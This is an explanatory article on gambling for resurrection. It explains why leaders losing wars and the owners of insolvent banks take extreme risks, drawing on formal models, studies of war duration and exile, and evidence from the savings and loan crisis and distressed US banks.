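# Gambling for resurrection: why actors facing likely failure take extreme risks

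## The basic calculation and Downs and Rocke's model of leaders at war

In political science and economics, gambling for resurrection means choosing a riskier course because the present one leads to near-certain failure, even when the risk is bad on average for the people who bear the losses. The usual example is a political leader who is losing a war. If the war ends on the terms now on offer, voters will remove the leader from office. Another offensive will probably fail, and many more soldiers will die in it. But it might succeed, and if it fails, the leader loses only an office that he or she would almost certainly have lost anyway.

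Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, gave the best-known formal version of this argument for leaders at war. Economists make much the same argument about insolvent banks. Both leaders and bank owners face a survival threshold: if the result falls below it, they lose the office or the firm, no matter how large the shortfall. A short calculation shows why actors below that threshold view risk differently.

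### Why a likely loser wants a wider spread of results

Let the result of a policy be a number, with higher numbers for better results. The leader cannot know the result in advance but does know its average, m, and its standard deviation, s, which measures how widely the possible results spread around that average. Suppose that the results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the leader stays in office if the result is at least T. Then:

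chance of survival = Φ((m − T)/s)

For any number z, Φ(z) (Φ is capital phi) is the share of the area under a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies to the left of z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. The probability of survival therefore depends only on the gap between the average and the threshold, divided by the spread.

If a leader's present policy will on average end one unit short of the threshold, with s equal to 1, the ratio is −1 and the chance of survival is 16%. A riskier plan with the same average and twice the spread has a ratio of −1/2, which raises the chance to 31%. If the riskier plan also lowers the average by 0.3, the ratio is −1.3/2, or −0.65, and the chance is 26%, still higher than under the present policy. For a leader who stands one unit above the threshold, doubling the spread lowers the chance of survival.

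| Average result, relative to the threshold | Spread (s) | Chance of survival | Chance of a result 3 or more units below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below | 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 1 below | 2 | 31% | 16% |
| 1.3 below | 2 | 26% | 20% |
| 1 above | 1 | 84% | under 0.01% |
| 1 above | 2 | 69% | 2% |

The leader has no selfish reason to care about the figures in the right-hand column. Moving from the first row to the third makes a disaster about nine times as likely and lowers the average result, but it still improves the leader's chance of survival. That chance depends only on the ratio of the shortfall to the spread, so doubling the spread helps anyone below the threshold as long as it does not also double the shortfall. In this example, the average could fall by almost a full unit and the leader would still benefit. The gain is limited, however, because as s grows, the ratio approaches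 zero and the chance of survival approaches 50% without ever reaching it.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, use the same formula to model when leaders start international disputes. A leader's general performance varies with standard deviation σ. A dispute adds an uncertain result with standard deviation γ, so the standard deviation in the denominator grows from σ to √(σ² + γ²). Their historical examples include both good and bad outcomes for leaders. Menachem Begin ordered an airstrike on an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before Israel's 1981 election, and his party finished narrowly first. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the Suez Crisis of 1956.

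Leaders in this model also have private views on whether a dispute is worth having. A secure leader starts one only if they want it enough to outweigh the added risk of losing office, while a leader who is likely to lose office anyway starts one unless they strongly oppose it. Valenzuela Correa and Smith note that leaders survive in office in most months. The added risk therefore usually deters leaders, and the gamble appeals to the minority who already expect to lose office.

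The calculation favors a gamble only under three conditions. First, the actor's loss must level off, so that past some threshold a worse result does the actor little or no further harm. If a leader faced exile after a narrow defeat and execution after a crushing one, the personal loss would keep growing and a wild offensive would look less attractive. Second, the expected result must be below that threshold. Third, the actor must have some control over variance, meaning how widely results spread around their average (in statistics, the square of s). A general with only one possible plan cannot gamble. A fourth condition, that somebody else bears the rest of the loss, isn't needed for the leader to want the gamble, but it creates the conflict of interest between the leader and everyone else.

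For a political leader, the cut-off comes from removal from office. For a bank's shareholders, it comes from limited liability, the rule that they can lose no more than they invested. A company or state that is behind in a race faces a cut-off when most of the prize goes to the winner.

### Why voters would set such a threshold

The calculation takes the threshold as given. Downs and Rocke explain why voters cannot easily avoid the problem by setting no threshold or a more sensible one.

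Downs and Rocke treat war as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on a better-informed party, the agent, to act on its behalf. Here the principal is the constituency, the people who can keep or dismiss a chief executive, and the agent is the executive. The executive is likely to know much more than the constituency about a possible foreign intervention. The constituency is also unsure what kind of executive it has. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, describe the model as one in which the leader has private information about both the outcome of a potential conflict and the leader's own type, adventurous or timid.

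Citizens therefore need to deter two kinds of executive. An overly aggressive one will enter wars that citizens would refuse if they had the facts, and an overly passive one will stay out of interventions that they would have wanted. Because citizens need to deter both, they cannot simply dismiss anyone who goes to war.

Downs and Rocke conclude that, with so much uncertainty, citizens must decide whether to keep an executive based on how the war turned out, not on whether it looked advisable beforehand. Ideally, they would judge whether the war was worth starting, given what the executive knew at the time. But citizens can see only the outcome. They do not have the executive's knowledge, and an executive who has made a bad bet has every reason to describe it as a good one that went wrong.

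Such a rule deters reckless wars. A peacetime executive who stands comfortably above the threshold is in the position of the last two rows of the table, where extra risk lowers the chance of keeping office. But if a war starts anyway and goes badly, the executive drops below the threshold, and the same rule then discourages making peace. Downs and Rocke define this as the "gambling for resurrection" effect and call it paradoxical. The executive continues an unsuccessful war that a well-informed principal would end, because the executive would lose office by ending it in present circumstances.

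If citizens forgave any executive who cut a failed war short, an adventurous executive could start a war at little personal risk, take the credit if it went well, and withdraw without penalty if it did not. Forgiveness would end bad wars sooner but would probably also produce more of them. Which effect is larger depends on how common adventurous executives are and how much damage a prolonged war does, neither of which can be determined from the model alone.

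The rule has two other drawbacks, which arise even if nobody gambles. The constituency will sometimes dismiss an effective executive who did nothing wrong, and a well-meaning executive may lose office after making the best possible decision in a difficult case. Suppose an intervention has a 70% chance of success and every informed citizen would approve it. If citizens judge by outcomes, three in ten of the executives who order such an intervention will lose their jobs. Later executives may well notice this and become more reluctant to order justified interventions, even though citizens also wanted to prevent that passivity.

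Downs and Rocke's 1995 book *Optimal Imperfection?* makes the argument part of a wider account of how domestic politics affects foreign policy. In that account, uncertainty matters more because of how people respond to the possibility of mistakes than because of the mistakes it causes. Citizens who are unsure how well their leaders represent them adopt decision rules to cope, and those rules can lead to gambling for resurrection. The book similarly treats the weak enforcement provisions of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, as a way to cope with interest groups whose demands for protection vary unpredictably. On this view, a needlessly long war does not prove that voters chose a foolish rule, since they may have had no better one.

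### The same gamble under full information

Goemans and Fey dispute that the problem comes from the executive's private knowledge and that better-informed citizens would solve it. In their model, leaders gamble even though everybody knows the expected result of the war.

The outcome of a dispute between two countries is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is best for country 1 and 0 is best for country 2. Each country's leader stays in office if more than half of the selectorate, a group of n people, supports them. Each member's probability of supporting the leader rises linearly with the country's result. Leaders care only about office, and value keeping it at 1 and losing it at 0. They have no built-in taste for risk, so any appetite for a risky war must come from how results turn into majorities.

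A leader's chance of keeping office, plotted against the result of the war, forms an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat where the war is going terribly, steep around the point where half the selectorate is loyal, and flat again where the leader is safe. With a selectorate of 200, for example, a result that makes each member 45% likely to support the leader gives the leader less than one chance in ten of a majority, but at 55% the chance is better than nine in ten. On the lower part of the curve, an improvement adds more to the leader's chances than an equal setback takes away, and on the upper part the opposite is true. Leaders therefore seek risk when outcomes are poor and avoid it when outcomes are good. As the selectorate grows, the curve approaches the sharp threshold T in the earlier calculation.

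Goemans and Fey let each leader choose any gamble whose average equals the result that everyone now expects. In practice, they suggest, a leader can strip soldiers from one part of the front and mass them for a breakthrough elsewhere, or can try a new weapon or strategy. For a losing leader, the best gamble in their central case has just two possible results, one good enough to make survival likely and the other total defeat. Suppose the leader of country 1 needs a result of about 0.5 and expects 0.2. A plan that brings 0.5 two times in five, and 0 the rest of the time, also averages 0.2, but it raises the chance of survival from almost nothing to about 40%. The leader gains little from a result better than 0.5, and total defeat is no worse for the leader than a milder one. Lopsided gambles like this can also give a losing leader more than a 50% chance of survival, which a bell curve cannot.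 A leader who expected 0.4 could reach about 80%.

Goemans and Fey concede that real leaders may not have such a convenient plan available. They also assume that war has no costs, to keep the model simple. But since the losing leader strictly prefers the gamble to the expected result, the gamble can still be worth taking if it somewhat lowers the average result, as in the example above, where it lowered the average by 0.3.

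In Goemans and Fey's model, the winning side sometimes offers better terms to avoid a gamble. The leader of country 1 can make an offer or start a gamble. The leader of country 2 can accept an offer or reject it and gamble. If country 1 starts a gamble, country 2's leader can make it riskier but not safer. When country 2 is losing, the leader of country 1 is secure, dislikes risk, and would make some concessions to avoid it, but generous terms reduce that leader's support at home. Goemans and Fey prove that, with large selectorates, the two sides then settle if the outcome matters more to the winning side's selectorate. If it matters more to the losing side's, the concessions needed to save one leader would endanger the other, and the losing leader gambles. When country 1 is losing, its leader also gambles, because country 2 will not accept less than it already expects. Goemans and Fey apply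 this reasoning to Germany's decision in 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare.

Voters in this model would be better off if they could promise in advance not to punish a leader who starts from a weak position. They cannot make this promise believable, because the leader can foresee that after a bad result it will be too late to prevent a gamble, and voters will have no reason to keep a leader who did badly.

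So private information is not necessary for the gamble, though it may still matter a lot in actual wars. Goemans and Fey keep their model simple by assuming the link between results and support, so their voters do not choose a strategy. If everyone knows that a leader began in a hopeless position, it is not obvious why citizens should hold the outcome against that leader. In Downs and Rocke's model, citizens have a reason to punish failure, which is to deter bad decisions they cannot observe. Goemans and Fey defend their assumption only as a reasonable one about political behaviour, particularly where the military and the selectorate are closely connected.

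The disagreement matters for choosing a remedy. If hidden information causes the problem, better public knowledge of how a war is going should help citizens end hopeless wars. If the cause is that voters cannot commit themselves, such knowledge will do little, and the fate of leaders who lose would have to change.

### Psychological explanations

People also take risks to escape losses for reasons unrelated to removal from office. Many who would turn down a fair bet when they are ahead will accept one to avoid a certain loss. Others persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which is the sunk-cost fallacy. A leader with either tendency would fight on much as one gambling for resurrection would.

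Goemans and Fey say explicitly that the leaders in their model do not seek or avoid risk for psychological reasons. Their argument would apply even to a leader who had no feelings about past losses and would end the war at once if voters could credibly promise not to punish him for it. Their explanation and the psychological one predict different behavior when the threat of removal changes. A ruler whom nobody can remove does not need to gamble to stay in office, but may still commit more troops because he hates to accept defeat. A single decision to fight on will rarely show which explanation is right, because a leader who faces removal over a war has usually already lost a great deal in it.

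## Do threatened leaders start and prolong wars?

The argument about political leaders leads to two predictions, one much better supported than the other. The first is that leaders who expect to lose office will start conflicts, hoping that a success will save them. Political scientists usually call this diversionary war. The second is that leaders who are losing a war and expect to be punished for it will refuse to stop fighting. Downs and Rocke had the second in mind when they defined gambling for resurrection.

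### Starting a conflict

Comparing secure and insecure leaders will not settle the first prediction, because insecurity may lead to conflict, but conflict may also make a leader insecure. Chiozza and Goemans tried to separate the two effects in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003). They also studied individual leaders, whereas most earlier studies had used countries as the unit of analysis. They criticized that use of countries again in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets* (2004). The difference matters in a year like 1953, when the United States had two presidents and only the second, Eisenhower, started a crisis with Guatemala.

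Chiozza and Goemans analyzed 1,364 leaders between 1919 and 1992, with 7,776 observations, one for each year a leader held office. They first used background facts about the leader and the country to estimate how likely each leader was to lose office that year and how likely to start an international crisis. They then used each estimate to help explain the other outcome. This works only if some facts affect one outcome but not the other. They assume, for example, that a leader's age affects the risk of losing office but not the decision to start a crisis, and that the number of a country's borders affects the decision to start a crisis but not the risk of losing office.

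Contrary to the prediction, leaders at high risk of losing office were about a third as likely to start a crisis as leaders at low risk. For a democratic leader, the estimated chance of starting one in a given year fell from 2.8% at low risk to 0.9% at high risk. Leaders were also more likely to lose office when the estimated risk of a crisis was higher, so Chiozza and Goemans did not find that people rally behind a leader when a crisis threatens.

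The evidence did support one part of the gambling argument, that success helps the leader. Without that benefit, a gamble would make no sense. A democratic leader at peace had a 16.8% chance of losing office in a given year, compared with 8.6% after a victory, 9.2% after a draw and 14.9% after a defeat. The figure after a defeat is statistically indistinguishable from the peacetime figure. On these numbers, leaders gain a lot from winning and risk little by losing, so it is puzzling that insecure leaders do not start more crises. Part of the explanation may be that leaders choose which crises to enter, and those who stayed out may have had good reason to expect a worse result than those who went in.

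Another reason not to read too much into the finding is that Chiozza and Goemans estimate a single slope for all leaders, so insecurity must either encourage conflict at every level of risk or discourage it at every level. But the gamble appeals only to the minority of leaders who are more likely to fall than to survive, and the caution of the rest could easily hide this small group's behavior.

Chiozza and Goemans later gave a different answer. Their 2003 analysis had counted every kind of removal alike, but in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) they argue that the manner of removal matters. Leaders who expect a regular removal, such as an election defeat, have little to gain and much to lose from an international conflict, while the opposite is true of leaders who expect a coup or a revolution. They tested this argument on more than 80 years of conflict.

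The distinction fits the idea of a cut-off loss better than a simple count of removals does. A dictator who expects a coup may face prison or death whether or not he has also lost a war, while a prime minister who loses an election keeps his freedom and perhaps a political future that a failed war would destroy. But Chiozza and Goemans arrived at this narrower prediction after the original, broader one had failed.

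More recent data do not settle the question. Valenzuela Correa and Smith derive the gamble in their model but do not test it. They instead test how dispute onset changes with a leader's time in office, using monthly records for 178 nations from 1840 to 2014. New democratic and autocratic leaders start disputes at similar rates. As the years pass, autocrats become more likely to start them and democratic leaders less likely. They attribute the rise among autocrats to growing security, which in their account, as in the 2003 study, makes it easier to start a conflict. Saddam Hussein, for example, had been in power for about ten years when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and he stayed in power after losing.

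Valenzuela Correa and Smith also found that in democracies since 1945, an approaching election had no consistent effect on disputes. This is equally consistent with a few desperate leaders gambling before elections while the rest avoid trouble, and with nobody gambling. Telling these apart would require knowing how each leader rated their own chances, which Valenzuela Correa and Smith say they have no reliable way to measure.

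### Germany's submarine decision of January 1917

None of this evidence concerns leaders who are already losing a war. Chiozza and Goemans counted only new crises because they considered continuing a crisis a different decision from starting one. For the second prediction, Goemans and Fey provide a case in which the leaders left a record of what they expected. They trace Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines would sink merchant ships, including those of neutral countries, without warning.

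By the end of 1916, German leaders thought they were losing. Erich Ludendorff, one of the two generals who directed the army, later wrote that if the war lasted, "our defeat seemed inevitable". They also feared that a modest peace would ruin them at home. The Socialists had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the ruling elite refused to reward workers for their sacrifices with political reform. It hoped to reward them instead with conquered land for settlement and with payments from the enemy that would keep taxes down. A peace without such gains might bring down the monarchy. British leaders could satisfy their own working class by extending the vote, as they did in 1918, so their hold on power depended less on the peace terms.

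On 19 December 1916 the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, publicly demanded full reparation and guarantees against Prussian militarism. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse and might respond with its submarines, but they preferred that risk to offering terms generous enough to avoid it.

The submarine campaign widened the range of possible results in both directions. It might sink so much British shipping that Britain would negotiate before the United States could intervene in strength. But it would probably also bring the United States into the war, and Germany would then face a far worse defeat. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were mistaken, they asked him where it would stand by autumn if it had not used the submarines, rather than defending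 their forecast. The generals also saw the danger. Paul von Hindenburg, Ludendorff's superior, noted on 8 January, "We count upon war with America". The Emperor and his advisers approved the campaign the next day, and on 2 April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

Goemans and Fey consider two other explanations, one of which is that Germany wanted to signal its resolve. They reply that Germany had already begun unrestricted submarine campaigns in 1915 and 1916, so Britain would have learned nothing new from a third. This is not very convincing, because Germany had backed down both times, and Britain could have learned quite a lot from a refusal to back down again. The leaders' stated aims are better evidence against the signaling explanation. Ludendorff hoped for a shortage of shipping severe enough to make Britain accept a "sensible peace", which is a material effect and not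 a signal.

The other possibility is that German leaders distrusted any settlement and wanted a stronger position as insurance against a future attack. But Goemans and Fey find no sign that this distrust had suddenly grown. The government was also willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, over the army's objections, even though this would have made Germany harder to defend. In return it wanted its colonies back, which had economic value but would have been little use in a European war.

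Goemans and Fey chose this case because it changed the course of history, and they concede that it cannot replace a test on many wars. The case also leaves some doubt about motive, because a German leader with no personal stake might have gambled too if he believed that a slow defeat would ruin the country anyway. On this point, Goemans and Fey rely on historians who judge that the elite feared losing its privileges at least as much as military defeat.

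### Which leaders refuse to settle

If the gambling argument is right, leaders who are losing a war should fight longest when a disastrous defeat would bring them no worse punishment than a moderate one. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, tested this across many wars. He distinguished three fates for a defeated leader: staying in power, losing power, and losing power and also suffering exile, imprisonment or death. He compared democracies, dictatorships and the mixed regimes between them. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to suffer the third fate after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. Wars that a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than other wars, and more people on both sides died in battle.

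This evidence fits the theory more closely than a finding that frightened leaders keep fighting, because it depends on where the punishment levels off as well as how severe it is. But mixed regimes may differ from others in ways unrelated to their leaders' fates. Regime type also cannot explain why a government refuses terms one year and accepts them the next, since a country's regime seldom changes during a war.

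Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, defines a culpable leader as one who was in power when the war began, or who took over during the war and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Using data she collected herself, Croco found that domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose but spare other leaders who lose. This supports the argument that fear of punishment gives some leaders a reason to gamble. She also found that culpable leaders are more likely to achieve favorable outcomes, which is harder to interpret because gambling should produce more bad defeats as well as more victories. Culpable leaders might do better because they start wars they expect to win, or because they try harder when their own careers are at stake.

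Results from civil wars match the prediction more closely. Prorok's *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (2016) studied both government and rebel leaders. Its definition of a responsible leader is close to Croco's but also includes leaders with family ties to the one who began the war. Responsible leaders who did badly were between 65% and 96% more likely than others to be punished with loss of power, exile, prison or death. They were 69% less likely to make concessions to end the war. They were also 315% more likely, or about four times as likely, to end it in either a major victory or a total defeat.

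Here both good and bad results become more common, as they should if leaders are choosing greater variance. The two findings overlap, however, because a war that does not end in compromise has to end in some other way. Fewer concessions will therefore tend to mean more extreme outcomes even if no leader chooses a riskier military plan. In *Led Astray*, Prorok (2018) used data on rebel and state leaders from 1980 to 2011 and found that civil wars were less likely to end while responsible leaders held power.

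The main difficulty with all these comparisons is that leaders do not change at random. A country may replace the leader who began a war because it is already tired of fighting. When the successor then makes peace, the cause appears to be that the successor was not responsible for the war. Prorok points to Colombia, where peace talks with the FARC rebels began in 2012, shortly after leaders who bore no responsibility for the war took over on both sides. That timing fits her argument, but it would also fit a conflict in which both sides had come to want a settlement and accepted leaders who would pursue one.

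Leaders who began a war have been in office at least since it started, so the effect of responsibility for the war is hard to separate from the effect of long tenure. Uzonyi and Wells (2016), in *Domestic Institutions, Leader Tenure and the Duration of Civil War*, argue that long-serving leaders fight longer civil wars because the rebels who take up arms against them already know what policies to expect. If so, such a leader's war could be long even if the leader did not fear punishment.

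Wars can also continue for reasons that have little to do with any one leader's career. Each side may have private information about its own strength and an incentive to exaggerate it, so that only further fighting shows which side is stronger. Or the two sides may agree on a fair settlement but not trust each other to keep it. Rebels who disarm, for instance, can no longer force the government to honor its promises. Neither problem should disappear just because one side changes its leader. Prorok's and Croco's results are therefore some evidence that these explanations are incomplete, but either could still explain a particular war. Fear of punishment can also be a form of distrust, when a leader would accept the terms on offer but doubts that the winners will leave him alone afterwards.

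### Scapegoats and safe exits

If fear of punishment keeps leaders fighting, anything that reduces the punishment should make it easier to stop. A leader might reduce it by blaming someone else. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the Decider's Dilemma*, argue that the foreign minister is a convenient scapegoat who, as chief diplomat, can be blamed for failing to negotiate an acceptable peace. They studied 84 wars between states from 1849 to 2003 and found that a war was more likely to end in defeat, and therefore to end sooner, when the losing country replaced its foreign minister.

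This result is fragile. Replacing the minister had no effect in the study's simplest model. An effect appeared only after adjusting for unobserved causes that might lead both to a dismissal and to the end of the war. The study also did not test whether leaders who dismissed a minister later escaped punishment, which is the purpose of a scapegoat.

Their figures are also a problem for the culpability argument. In the raw data, about 25% of culpable leaders' wars were still going after two years, compared with about 15% for other leaders. But once Quiroz Flores and colleagues controlled for other factors, culpability had no significant effect on when wars ended. They say they would expect this if leaders can pass the blame to a minister. But to show it, they would need to compare culpable leaders who replaced a minister with those who did not, and their models do not make that comparison with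 other leaders as a baseline.

Exile is another way out. In 1979 the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, whose government had killed several hundred thousand people, fled as enemy forces approached his capital and lived out his life in comfort in Saudi Arabia. In 2011 the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi had offers of sanctuary from several states but fought until he died. In *The Price of Justice*, a conference paper, Krcmaric (2014) attributes the difference to the 1998 arrest of Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, by British police. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes, and it gave leaders with a record of atrocities reason to doubt that exile would be safe.

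Krcmaric compared leaders who had presided over the killing of at least 1,000 noncombatants with leaders who had not. He calls the first group culpable, meaning responsible for mass killing, not for starting a war. Between 1960 and 1997, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. From 1998 to 2010, leaders implicated in mass killing were about one-seventh as likely as the others to go into exile. A general decline in exile would not explain the change, because only the implicated leaders had anything to fear from foreign courts. When Krcmaric used the data to estimate the year of the sharpest break, the result was 1997, the last year before the arrest.

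The arrest clearly seems to have made exile less common among leaders implicated in mass killing, but Krcmaric's evidence that it also made their civil wars longer is weaker. After 1998, a civil war was about half as likely to end at any given time if the country had such a leader. Before 1998, the estimate pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

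Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, also conclude that leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when losing office has less severe consequences. Prorok advises mediators to address the personal security of leaders responsible for the war as well as the political issues.

The offer is hard to make believable. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, gave up power in 2003 in return for a home in Nigeria, whose president announced that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. Western governments and human rights groups pressed Nigeria to give Taylor up, and President George W. Bush refused to meet Nigeria's president until it did. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Any leader who now receives a similar offer can see that the host may hand him over once he has given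 up his army.

Krcmaric notes that if leaders who commit atrocities lose the chance to retire safely, that should discourage some of them from committing atrocities. Mediators who end one war by promising a leader safety, and keep the promise, may weaken that deterrent for leaders elsewhere. Neither his data nor Prorok's show how large that effect would be.

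## Insolvent banks: limited liability and what distressed banks do

A bank's shareholders own whatever is left after the bank has paid its debts, and limited liability means that they never have to make up a shortfall. If the bank's assets turn out to be worth A and its debts are D, then:

value of the shares = max(0, A − D)

Under limited liability, a bank's shareholders receive the larger of zero and the bank's assets minus its debts. The survival threshold is the point where assets equal debts. Shareholders keep every dollar above that threshold but get nothing below it, whether the bank is short by a dollar or a billion dollars.

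Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and deposits of 100, and the government insures all the deposits. If the bank closes now, its shares are worth nothing and the insurer pays out 5. The bank could instead put all its assets into a venture that will be worth 150 with probability 0.2 and 60 with probability 0.8.

| | Stop now | Gamble succeeds (20%) | Gamble fails (80%) | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
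| Value of assets | 95 | 150 | 60 | 78 |
| Shareholders receive | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Depositors receive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insurer loses | 5 | 0 | 40 | 32 |

The gamble lowers the expected value of the assets by 17. Shareholders still expect to gain 10, because the insurer's expected loss rises by 27.

Without insurance, depositors would share 95 if the bank stopped now but could expect only 68 if it gambled, so they would try to withdraw their money or demand a much higher interest rate. With insurance, they receive 100 either way, and the bank can attract new deposits to pay for the gamble.

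*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) traces this argument to two papers from the 1970s. Jensen and Meckling (1976) showed that shareholders of an indebted firm can gain at the lenders' expense by making the firm riskier. Merton (1977) showed that deposit insurance works like a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price. In effect, the bank's owners can hand its assets to the insurer, which takes over its debts to depositors. This right is worth more when the assets are riskier.

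Shareholders always gain from a better result, whereas a political leader who is already safely in office gains little. Limited liability can therefore tempt the owners of a healthy bank to gamble too, but they have more to lose. If the bank in the example had assets of 110, its shares would be worth 10 without the gamble, which is what the gamble offers shareholders on average. If its assets were above 110, the shareholders would turn the gamble down.

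### The savings and loan crisis

The standard example is the crisis of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. Thrifts held mostly fixed-rate home mortgages, so when interest rates soared around 1980, they paid more for deposits but earned little more on their loans. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, an official history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982 if intangible assets such as goodwill are excluded. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The fund that insured thrift deposits, which was separate from the FDIC, had $6.3 billion.

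The government let insolvent thrifts stay open. Regulators cut the capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3% and accepted accounting methods that overstated capital. Congress and several states also let thrifts make riskier investments, including loans to property developers for the full appraised value of a project. Thrifts' total assets grew by 56% in three years, and insolvent thrifts were allowed to grow too. Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983. To fund their growth, Empire and other Texas thrifts paid about one percentage point more interest on large deposits than commercial banks did.

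The final bill was about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Comparing this with the $25 billion estimate exaggerates the cost of delay, because the later figure includes years of interest and inflation. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) makes a fairer comparison by estimating what the cleanup would have cost if every thrift had lost money only at the rate of mutual thrifts, which belonged to their depositors and had no outside shareholders. Including interest to 1993, the cleanup would have cost just under $60 billion, compared with an actual cost of $140 billion on the same basis.

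Not all of the extra loss came from gambling for resurrection. Regulators chartered nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986, and their owners could take large risks with very little of their own money. Limited liability and deposit insurance gave these owners a reason to take such risks, but they were not trying to escape an already likely failure.

Akerlof and Romer also argue that many owners were looting rather than gambling, by which they mean taking as much money as possible out of a firm and leaving it to fail. If owners can pay themselves more than the firm is really worth, they do best by taking the money and defaulting on the firm's debts. If lax accounting let the owners of the bank in the example pay themselves 10 before it closed, they would get for certain what the gamble offers only on average.

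The two strategies call for different behavior. A gambler keeps the profits if the loans do well, so it has a reason to pick loans that might be repaid. But many thrifts ignored basic precautions, and some did not even ask borrowers to fill out an application. At Empire, developers and the thrift's owners sold land back and forth at rising prices to justify inflated appraisals. The thrift then made loans large enough to cover several years of their own interest, so a worthless project could appear sound during that time while the thrift reported the interest and fees as income.

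It is hard to say how much of the loss came from looting. Akerlof and Romer list thrifts that government investigators suspected of fraud, which together cost $54 billion, but they call this an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. They also cite Benjamin Esty's finding that 26.8% of thrifts with shareholders failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1% of mutual thrifts. Owners' incentives evidently mattered, but either gambling or looting would produce this difference. The crisis is therefore weaker evidence for gambling for resurrection than its status as the standard example suggests.

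### What distressed banks did

Ben-David and colleagues tested the prediction on US commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that each included a banking crisis. They used quarterly reports from 15,915 banks in the first period and 8,131 in the second. They counted a bank as distressed in a given quarter if it was in the bottom tenth for its period on two measures at once. The first is the equity ratio, or equity (assets minus debts) divided by assets. The second is the Z-score:

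Z = (return on assets + equity ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

This measures the bank's distance from default as the number of standard deviations of losses that would wipe out its capital. Like the survival formula for leaders, it divides a distance from failure by a spread. About 4% of quarterly observations in the first period and 3% in the second met both conditions. Distressed banks were roughly 20 percentage points more likely than others to fail within three years, while the average bank's chance of failing was about 2%.

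On average, these banks borrowed less and took less risk, the opposite of what one would expect if they were gambling. Over the following year, outside the 2009–2011 crisis, their assets shrank by about 8% and their deposits by about 9%, compared with other banks at the same time. They closed branches and reduced staff. They cut dividends by about 25% in the first period and 30% in the second, and raised new equity, mostly from parent companies. Their equity ratio rose by about 0.8 percentage points, a large change for banks whose average ratio was 4.3% in the first period and 5.7% in the second. They were also losing about 7% of their equity every quarter, so the ratio would have fallen if they had done nothing.

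The improvement was smaller in 2009–2011. Distressed banks that received no government capital raised their equity ratio by only about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because they issued little new equity.

Measures of risk also improved. The average distressed bank's Z-score more than doubled in the first period, and its earnings became less volatile in both periods. In the second period, distressed banks moved toward assets that regulators considered safer. They also lowered their deposit rates slightly, whereas the aggressive thrifts had raised theirs.

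Some of the improvement in the Z-score may be regression to the mean, since banks selected for unusually volatile earnings will tend to have steadier earnings a year later even if they change nothing. To address this for the balance-sheet results, Ben-David and colleagues compared each bank with its own average over the previous five years, and found even larger reductions in debt. But they ran this check only for the second period, and not on the risk measures.

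Survivorship is another concern, because the main analysis included only banks that stayed open for a year and so might have missed those that gambled and lost. Ben-David and colleagues got similar though noisier results when they looked only one quarter ahead, before as many banks had dropped out. They also found that banks that later failed had been shrinking too. There were two exceptions in 1985–1994. Banks that failed within two quarters had reduced their equity, and distressed banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than those that survived. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found a similar pattern in US data from 1863 to 2024, with failing banks relying increasingly on expensive funding from outside their core deposits. A bank might do this to fund a gamble or because its regular depositors are leaving.

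Ben-David and colleagues looked for hidden risk in banks' loans to their own executives, which managers might use to help themselves in ways that ordinary risk measures miss. They found that these loans fell. They also argue that a hidden gamble would have to escape several different measures and go unnoticed by the bank's trading partners.

They state three limits to their results. The results describe the average distressed bank, so some banks may well have gambled. The incentive to gamble may also have had some effect, since without it banks might have reduced risk even more. And banks may have taken risks that the data do not capture. An earlier version of the study, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019), went further and concluded that none of the results fitted a gambling strategy.

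The study is also limited because it covers commercial banks but not thrifts, which are the subject of the usual story. In addition, most of its distressed banks were still solvent on paper and did not fail within three years. The argument for gambling is strongest when failure is nearly certain, and a bank with a good chance of recovery may do better by playing safe.

### What may hold banks back

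A banking licence is valuable because it lets the owners earn future profits, but it discourages gambling only if the bank has a realistic chance of keeping the licence. Suppose the licence is worth 20 to the owners if the bank survives. A bank with assets of 110 and deposits of 100 is then worth 30 to them if it plays safe, but only 14 on average if it takes the gamble in the example, so they refuse. If the bank has assets of 95 and regulators are about to close it, the owners get nothing if they don't gamble and 14 on average if they do. The licence makes the gamble more attractive to these owners, because they will lose it unless they gamble and win.

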